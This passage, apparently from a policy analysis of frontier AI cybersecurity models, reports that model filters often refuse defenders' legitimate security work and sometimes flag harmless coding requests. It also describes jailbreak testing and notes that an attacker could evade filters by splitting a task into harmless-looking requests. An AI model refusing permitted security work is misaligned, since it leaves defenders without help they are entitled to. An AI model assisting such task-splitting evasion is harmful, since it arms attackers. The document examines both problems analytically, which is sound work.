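Large vendors benefited most. Microsoft, Google and others got Mythos Preview first, along with most of the $100 million in free use that Anthropic had promised, and they own the source code of their products. Anthropic reported in June that many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new code for flaws before release.

Volunteer maintainers were in a weaker position, at least at first. IAPS pointed out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, so independent researchers had little reason to spend thousands of dollars finding bugs for projects that pay little or nothing for reports. Money is now less of an obstacle. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had given free scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. Anthropic added $35 million in credits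 in August and free scans through OSS Scanner in October. But credits pay only for computing. If a free scan reports 45 problems, as curl's did, and each takes two hours to assess and fix, the maintainers have 90 hours of unpaid work to do.

Most hospitals, schools and factories gain little from a better scanner because they cannot change the software they run. They can get help through a security vendor, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) recommends. OpenAI also promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, and Anthropic (2026) is sending engineers to work on site with the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Extra staff may help these organisations more than access to a model. In a 2024 survey of 150 industrial organisations, cited by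 IAPS, only 15% installed patches at least once a month. The obstacles respondents named included a shortage of staff or expertise (48%) and fear of downtime (47%).

Criminals can use public models, but the filters hinder them. One of Anthropic's external partners sent Fable 5 single requests to plan an attack, build an exploit or evade defences, and the model complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The test is weaker evidence about a patient attacker who splits a task into many harmless-looking requests. Some criminals have used Claude for real work, and they can also switch to open-weight models, which come without monitoring.

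Criminals also need skill to choose victims, stay unnoticed and turn stolen data into money, and those who already have it are likely to benefit most from AI. IAPS describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI early in 2026 against nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, this person took over hundreds of internal servers and copied hundreds of millions of citizens' records. This happened before Mythos Preview existed, so restricting access to the strongest model would not have prevented it.

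Few of these limits apply to a state with its own computing power, specialists and AI models. A wealthy state can run thousands of searches at once and train a model on the software a target uses. IAPS suggests that such a state could find zero-days on demand instead of relying on a stockpile that shrinks as others discover the same flaws. It would still need a copy of the target's software and enough luck to find a usable flaw in time. States without their own models depend much more on what American and Chinese companies offer them. The US government has a further advantage because Anthropic has committed to letting it test major new models before their release.

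### China's two-day reporting rule

China can also learn about flaws without searching for them. Since September 2021, regulations have required companies that make network products (broadly, hardware and software that connect to a network) to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. According to IAPS, China channels newly discovered flaws to the state, which either passes them to developers or keeps them for attacks.

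The advantage comes from the time between the report and the patch. Suppose the maintainers of the fictional image library confirm the flaw and then privately warn phone makers on 10 March. A Chinese phone maker reports it to the ministry by 12 March, and the patch comes out on 20 April. For 39 days the ministry knows of a flaw that nobody can patch, and machines whose owners are slow to update remain vulnerable for longer.

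The rule would become more valuable if AI found more flaws. If the ministry received 1,000 reports a year and each flaw stayed unpatched for another 39 days, it would know of about 107 unpatched flaws at any moment. With 5,000 reports a year, it would know of about 534. Most would be useless to a spy because they are minor or affect unimportant products. Faster patching would reduce the number, and patching within two days would leave almost no flaws to exploit before they are fixed.

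Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many reported flaws it has used in this way. The rule also has a defensive purpose, since a ministry that hears about flaws early can warn hospitals and power companies. Other governments collect such information too. The United States set up a vulnerability clearinghouse under an executive order of 2 June, and Anthropic has committed to taking part. The main difference is that China's rule requires companies to report every such flaw, whether or not they trust the government with it.

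### The dispute over restriction

Supporters of restriction can point to partners such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 Firefox flaws before the public could use a model of Mythos's class. The model's skill at exploitation was also new. When Carlini and colleagues tested two models on the same Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had already patched, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An unrestricted release in April would therefore have given attackers a skill at exploitation that they could not easily get elsewhere.

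Critics object that Glasswing left out most of the people who needed it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations in the programme after its June extension were at most 0.1% of them. Counting organisations understates the benefit, because a fix in a widely used operating system protects millions of people who never use the model. But nobody outside the programme could choose which software the model searched first. IAPS noted in the spring that Glasswing appeared to exclude Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose products control machinery in factories and power plants. Anthropic added partners in power and water in June, but did not announce a dedicated programme for industrial control systems until October.

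OpenAI has argued more generally that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective checks of identity and trustworthiness. In practice the two companies' policies have become similar, since OpenAI also keeps its most permissive models for users it has approved. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and so which security firms have an advantage over their competitors. Both companies also sell their own security products.

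Foreign defenders also have to worry about losing access. In June a US order cut off every foreign user immediately, and US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Allied institutions have had good access since then. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. A hospital in a country with no access agreement has to rely on whatever a local vendor can get, or on an open-weight model.

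Filters also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, and Hugging Face lost time to refusals during the break-in at the company. Radware, a security company, blames safeguards that treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the June suspension also affects ordinary programmers, because it flags more harmless coding requests. The Decoder notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

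Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions doesn't refute the complaint, because the filters mostly affect people doing security work. Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions a month, 30 of them by its security team. If the filters divert 27 of those 30 and 13 of the other 970 to a weaker model, the overall rate is 4%, but the security team's rate is 90%. Verification is meant to solve this, but it helps in an emergency only if the team has already been approved.

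The case for restriction is strongest for building exploits and weakest for reading code and spotting flaws, where filtering inconveniences defenders and barely hinders attackers. In Anthropic's tests, much weaker models matched what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in playing down that report, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the result.

Restricting access also helps only to the extent that defenders use the extra time it gives them. In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Anyone can now download K3.1 Pro, so a filter on Claude no longer keeps attackers from having a strong model. The filter can still deny them whatever Claude does better, which may include much of the work of developing exploits.
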